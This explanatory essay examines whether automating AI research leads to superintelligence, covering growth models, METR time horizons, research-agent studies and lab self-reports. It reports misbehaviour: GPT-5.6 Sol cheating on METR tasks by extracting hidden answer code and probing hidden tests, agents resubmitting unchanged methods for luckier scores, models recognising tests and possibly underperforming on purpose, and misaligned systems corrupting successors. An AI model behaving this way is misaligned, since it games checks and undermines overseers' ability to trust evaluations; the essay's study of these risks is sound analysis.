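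The growth model uses $\beta$ to account for ideas becoming harder to find, and shows that extra research effort can outweigh this effect. But Thorstad's demand for better evidence is fair, because Chan and colleagues concede that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Their estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have come from more chips.

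His objection is weaker against a short burst of growth. Davidson and Houlden expect software to run into limits eventually, but they place those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first system that can automate AI research. Progress could leave people well behind even if it slowed long before becoming infinite.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, and that the time needed to go once round the feedback loop is a neglected factor. Suppose training a new model always takes three months, and successive models multiply the level of software by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The level grows much faster than exponentially, but with only four new models a year, it is finite on every date. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that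 AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Automation could give a laboratory millions of AI researchers without giving it any more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by designing and choosing them better. If $\sigma$ is 0, researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all, so a laboratory that can run ten experiments learns the same amount whether its researchers have twenty ideas or twenty thousand.

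If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion from software alone is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, partly because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

They estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the more a laboratory responds by buying computing power instead of hiring, the higher its $\sigma$. The estimate was 2.58, which is high enough to allow an explosion.

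They then changed one assumption, counting not raw computing power but the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more computing power as the models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that reading, a shortage of experiments would stop the explosion.

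The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but think nobody has enough data to settle the question. The data behind both estimates are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption has little effect on the results if the true ratio was different but constant, but it could badly distort them if the ratio changed.

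A system that met Altman's criterion would choose better experiments, which would ease a shortage of computing power without removing it.

### Feedback below the threshold

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback is now. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

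Their condition multiplies three quantities. The first factor is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last is 6.5, which converts better algorithms into index points. The unknown in the middle, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more index point:

$$1\times\varepsilon\times6.5>1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\varepsilon>0.15.$$

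Each extra point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, or 9% a point. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

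Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain, since it would fall to about 10% if the return to research were 1.5 instead of 1. Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is evidence that an explosion hadn't started, but only weak evidence of whether one will.

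Acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

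### Better at research, but not at medicine

Even an explosion in AI research might not carry over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so they could accelerate while the broad ones lagged.

In the invented example below, each doubling of software takes three-quarters as long as the last and adds ten points to a system's research skill. Its medical skill gains less each time, perhaps because better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of medical data.

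| Doubling | Months taken | Research gain, points per month | Medical gain in total | Medical gain, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.83 | 10 points | 0.83 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.11 | 5 points | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 1.48 | 2.5 points | 0.37 |

Growth in research skill speeds up while growth in medical skill slows down, although both depend on the same software. The growth model can't represent this difference because $A$ is a single number. Davidson and Houlden expect systems that are significantly superhuman in many broad domains, but they don't model specific abilities. They assume that software improvements will keep raising capabilities as they have in recent years.

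That assumption has some support, because the same general methods have improved language models in many subjects. Cunningham and colleagues accept that their clean division is a strong simplification. They also describe how narrow progress could become broad. A system trying only to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use. Its successors could then learn medicine or law much as a gifted student does. Still, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in fields such as software and mathematics, where a system can check its own answers.

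### Fields where thinking isn't the constraint

In Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), Altman gave high-energy physics as an example of a field that may need new instruments. He said nobody knows whether a superintelligence could solve it using existing data, without a new particle accelerator, but he expected some delay because "the real world is slow and messy".

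Having to wait for experiments limits how fast a field advances, but a system can still be better at the field than people. Human physicists have to wait for the accelerator too. If a system designs better experiments and draws better conclusions from them, it is the better physicist, even if its discoveries take ten years to arrive. The same is true of a system that designs better drugs but has to wait for clinical trials.

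Slow experiments weaken the carry-over argument more when a system needs them to learn. In mathematics and coding, a model can make thousands of attempts, check which ones succeed and learn from the results. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Feedback in diplomacy is probably even worse, because a treaty may take a decade to succeed or fail, and even then people argue about why. A system also couldn't practise on thousands of real negotiations, and simulated ones would help only to the extent that the simulated diplomats behaved like real ones.

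### The most dangerous single ability

Some of the danger from an AI that excels at AI research doesn't depend on whether its skill carries over to other fields. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of systems that can fully build their own successors. Chan and colleagues worry that a system with goals its developers didn't intend could corrupt the models it helps build, while the people who might have noticed became less and less involved in the work.

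Other dangers require superiority in only a few more fields. A successor that was superhuman at hacking, or at designing viruses, could do enormous harm even if it were a poor negotiator. Superiority at medicine might not offset the virus threat, since a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

Skill at AI research may therefore deserve stricter safeguards than any other ability, though the ability to design viruses is arguably more dangerous because the harm is more direct. Either way, a government can regulate a dangerous system without calling it a superintelligence.

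### Supreme at AI research, weak at diplomacy

A system that far outperformed every AI researcher and laboratory chief, but was worse than ordinary professionals at medicine and diplomacy, would count as superintelligent under some existing definitions but not others.

| Definition | Is this system a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No, since it doesn't surpass people at all intellectual activities |
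| Bostrom, 1998 | No, if its weakness at diplomacy reflects poor social skills |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Only if medicine and diplomacy are among the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows |
| Genewein and colleagues | No, unless it still beats large groups of experts at virtually all tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, but it is "Recursive AI" if it can do the whole research cycle without people |
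| AI Futures Project | No, but it is a superintelligent AI researcher if its lead is large enough |
| Altman, August 2025 | Yes, unless "other people" includes doctors and diplomats |

How much the disagreement matters depends on how long the system would stay weak in those other fields. The *AI 2027* forecast puts about five months between a superintelligent AI researcher and superiority in every cognitive domain. Davidson and Houlden suppose, very roughly, that closing this gap might take four years at recent rates of progress. If research were running ten times faster by then, it would take about five months, and a system that met one kind of definition would soon meet the other. Without that speedup, a contract or law that defined superintelligence by AI research could apply for years to a system that still needed a doctor's help to treat a patient.

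## Tests of AI research ability, and who can grade them

Several groups now test AI systems by giving them AI research tasks and comparing their results with people's. The systems do well on tasks that software can score, but much worse when an expert has to judge the result.

In one of the most recent tests, published in November 2026, METR tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

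Training probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. It has improved models' coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but nobody can check thousands of research directions that way.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is best known for its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which has four steps:

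1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates or on the times from its own quality checks.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
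4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The fit uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, whatever the value of $b$.

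For an 80% chance, $(t/h)^b$ has to be 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if $b$ is 1, and only 45 minutes if $b$ is 0.5. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable on 12-hour tasks. The 12 hours is also the time people need for the task, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success on a single task near its horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

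Horizons have grown enormously, as these figures from Lee show:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here because METR had expanded its task set by then. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

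### When a model outgrows the test

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above that. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Estimating it requires tasks that the model usually fails, and METR was running out of them.

Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model still completes 80% of them. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives

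$$h=16\times4^{1/b}.$$

The horizon is 64 hours if $b$ is 1 and 256 hours if $b$ is 0.5. The model's results on the longest tasks are the same in both cases, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from a guess about how the curve continues beyond the data.

Cheating was a further problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

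| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a flaw. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Ignoring such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

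METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the time horizon contributed little to it.

### Well-defined tasks and messy work

The time horizon doesn't show whether a model is better than people, even where METR can measure it well. It relates the model's success rate to the time people take when they succeed, and leaves out how often people fail.

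The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a freelancer or a new employee would. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster. METR therefore warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an established professional does in a day.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to exclude open-ended problems and value judgements, and that none of the tasks involve working with or against anyone else. Witkin concludes that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since writing and debugging well-specified software is a real part of many jobs, including AI research. But he is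 right that a long horizon on such tasks is weak evidence about the rest of the work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests.

Equal multiples on METR's scale may not be equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 are near opposite ends of this easier range, so some of the rapid growth between them may reflect the scale.

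### The price of a faster training run

METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a particular language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, entrants have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% cut in training time takes people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR based this estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each step, and stresses that it is very uncertain.

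Six AI models then tried to improve an entry that was already highly optimised, with up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy about a 4% improvement, so people were still better value at the full budget. The results resemble those of RE-Bench, where AI agents led at first and experts overtook them when both had more time.

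### Two unpublished research questions

In the speedrun, researchers know exactly what to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions where someone first has to work out what would count as an answer. It uses a method called a shadow evaluation, which starts with a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An AI agent tried to answer the question and wrote its own paper, which one or more of the original authors graded. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the problem extremely well.

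One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is working with data unlike its usual data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and additional computing power for experiments.

The personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The graders criticised weakly justified experiments, small or hand-picked datasets, a lack of original contributions and prose that was very hard to follow. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

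The logs show that both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never found a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents kept sending drafts to AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. Each finished with more than half of its running-cost budget unspent.

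The agents did all the engineering, though. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This went better than expected, since most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the original software had caused the poor results. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but it ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

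Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The papers were poor enough that bias probably didn't decide the result, but closer cases would need better safeguards.

The experiment also had no human competitors working under the same time limit. The original authors spent months on their papers and the agents had six days, so the rejections don't show that people would have done better in the same time. A further experiment could give the same questions to researchers who hadn't worked on them, allow them six days, and mix their papers with the AI's before grading. That would test whether the AI outperforms people, as definitions of superintelligence require it to.

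### AI agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 against human competitors at finding training methods that make other AI models behave better. Chen and Kirchner worked on the study at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways that a model can behave against its developers' or users' intentions. They included agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, revealing private information and stating falsehoods despite having the correct information. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. For each method, they could train a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program then scored the result. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

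On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}.$$

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 0.4, while 0.9 and 0 would give zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. It also had to avoid clearly damaging the model's general abilities.

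The human competitors were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and on average the agents surpassed that idea after 6.4 hours. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the training hardware. The researchers earned $150 an hour.

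Chen and colleagues nevertheless don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could see a score, change their method and try again, whereas the researchers submitted one plan and could not revise it.

The agents also had more chances to be lucky. Their result for each failure was the best of about 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 would look about five points better than it really was, and the best of four about two points better. Some agents seem to have exploited this deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in most of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

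Luck doesn't fully explain the results, because for all ten failures the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Thirty new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. This suggests the agents didn't need human guidance, at least once people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

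Claude Opus 4.8 therefore failed badly in one study and outperformed experienced researchers in the other, probably in large part because of how the work was scored. Chen and colleagues' agents had a number to increase and quickly found out whether they had succeeded, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, a judgment nobody could reduce to a number. Altman's criterion, that a system should choose a laboratory's experiments better than its researchers do, requires both abilities.

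### Who can grade work above human level?

The human graders in these studies could recognise bad work because they understood the subject better than the AI did. Nobody could rely on that advantage when grading a superintelligence. How serious this problem is depends on what determines the grade.

| What settles the grade | Examples | What the grader has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
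| An outcome | Games, forecasts, the speed of a training run | Observe the result | It can take years and depend on luck |
| A checkable proof | Formal mathematics | Run the checker and understand the claim | Few fields have such proofs |
| Expert judgement | Choosing a research direction, judging a philosophical argument | Recognise work better than their own | Experts disagree and make mistakes |

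Outcomes are the easiest to grade. A beginner can see which of two chess programs won, even if both are far stronger than any person and the beginner can't follow their moves. A beginner can also grade forecasts once the events have happened.

Research can also be judged by its outcomes, but good ideas can take years to show results, and people see only the results of the approach they choose. If a laboratory split its computing budget between the AI system and the human researchers, it could at least see what each side's choices led to.

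Mathematical results can be checked right away. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can verify a proof even if it is too long or too strange for any mathematician to have found. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so specialists have to check those themselves.

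A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Someone who wanted to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers might carelessly write that for every number there is a larger one. Lean would accept a correct proof of that, but the proof would have nothing to do with primes. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is important. A system could produce thousands of correct results that no mathematician wants, and picking out any worthwhile ones would again take judgement.

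Expert judgement is the hardest to rely on. Suppose a panel picks the more promising of two research directions 80% of the time. A system that always picked correctly would agree with the panel only 80% of the time, while one that copied the panel's choices, mistakes included, would agree every time. If systems are scored by agreement with the panel, the better system gets the lower score. This may not have mattered in METR's November tests, where the models' work was presumably just worse, but it would matter for any system better than its graders.

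Experts don't agree with each other very well either. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The usual reply is that judging is easier than doing. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one, and an expert who would never have thought of an idea may see its value once someone explains it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the agents couldn't fix, which gives this reply some support. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

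AI can already shift opinions more than elite debaters can, at least in text, so a system might also persuade judges that its research direction was best when it wasn't. Asking for a fuller explanation could make this worse by giving the system more room to persuade.

Outsiders also often can't see what the experts saw. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says they didn't change its conclusions. When METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind a central estimate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Without that reasoning, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

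### Looking for contradictions

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr suggested a partial solution in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). A grader who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right.

Swapping the colours of all the pieces in a chess position, flipping the board and giving the move to the other side leaves the position exactly as good for the player to move. If a program rates that player as winning in one version and losing in the other, even a beginner can see that at least one rating must be wrong. Fluri and colleagues found that a strong chess program gave opposite ratings to some equivalent positions.

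But passing such a check proves very little. A program that judged positions only by counting the pieces would always give both versions the same verdict, yet still lose to any competent player. Likewise, a system that ranks research directions could be perfectly consistent because it always prefers the cheapest one. Developers could also train a system to avoid the contradictions graders look for, which might not fix its other mistakes.

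Failing a check also proves little about superintelligence, because the chess program made mistakes and was still far better than people.

### Models that know they are in a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do worse than it can. A low score would then be weak evidence that a system isn't superintelligent.

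Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. This method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

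## What laboratories report about AI in their own research

A laboratory can see how well its AI does research without an artificial test, because its staff give the AI real research work all day. It can count how much code the AI wrote, how many attempts succeeded and how often somebody had to step in. Outsiders have no such records, and the laboratory chooses which figures to publish. Most published figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research.

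### Code written by Claude

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. It considers this conservative, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. Its leaders have given an estimate of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

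Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. News articles later said this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that. Redwood also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

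The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), in a July note, tried to work out the real gain for a researcher who spent half the day coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of $M$ and coding took a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time, one standard formula from economics gives

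$$\text{uplift}=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.8.$$

Other formulas gave between 2.3 and 2.9. All of them assume that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the day. If it does, the true figure is higher. They also assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, $M$ is really 4 and the uplift is 2.

### Claude's results on research tasks

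Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

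Anthropic warns that the factor of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs don't speed up nearly that much. Comparing Claude with people is more informative, since both started from the same code. But Anthropic had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, so the task provides little evidence of whether Claude could choose either.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing Altman's criterion, the ability to choose what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

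The 64% win rate applies only to moments Anthropic picked because the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those results would win about 42% of the time overall. Testing whether Claude has better judgement than a laboratory's staff would require a random sample of moments.

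### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

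Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of it without leading. None reached AL5.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* calls for more public visibility into such work, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own models, which read Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model that overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the share, and no one outside Anthropic could detect the error.

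The boundary between AL3 and AL4 can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose Claude does 70% of a typical task in February and 80% in August, and the raters take "most of a task" to mean at least 75%. Typical tasks would all move from "collaborates" to "leads" in six months, although Claude's share grew by only ten percentage points. Averaging Claude's share of each task would avoid this, but somebody would have to estimate that share for every task.

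### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced on 6 September that it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled human a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

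Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure includes time agents spend on dead ends, so it doesn't mean each researcher has the help of three colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

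The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, which allows more experiments with or without AI agents.

The success rates are better evidence because they measure results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but an agent that needs help partway through a one-day task may need much more help with one that lasts several days.

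OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of it in August, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### From a share of the work to a speed-up

If AI does 80% of the work, research doesn't go 80% faster, or five times faster. The speed-up depends on how long the rest takes. Amdahl's law gives the calculation. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast as people did, the whole job goes

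$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast. The first term in the denominator is the time people still need for their part, and the second is the time AI needs for its own.

| Share that AI does | AI is 5 times as fast | AI is 50 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |

If AI does 26% of the work, making it ten times faster barely reduces the total time, because the 74% done by people takes up nearly all of it. Doubling the overall speed requires AI to do at least half of the work, however fast it is.

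It would be a mistake to put the published figures into the formula, though, because the formula uses a share of the time the work took before AI, while Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the share of the whole job is closer to 40%, and the speed-up at $k=50$ falls from 4.6 to about 1.6.

The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines of code a day, while AI adds 400 lines of tools that nobody would have bothered to write. AI's share is 80%, but the original work is no faster. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so it didn't save Anthropic four years. A commenter on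 Redwood Research's blog makes the same objection to any measure based on AI's share of the work.

Checking takes time as well. If reviewing AI's work takes a fraction $v$ of the time people once needed to do it, the speed-up becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k+sv}.$$

With $s=0.8$, $k=50$ and $v=0.2$, this is 2.7 instead of 4.6. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change as well, and found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving people to find the rest.

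### Anthropic's twofold threshold

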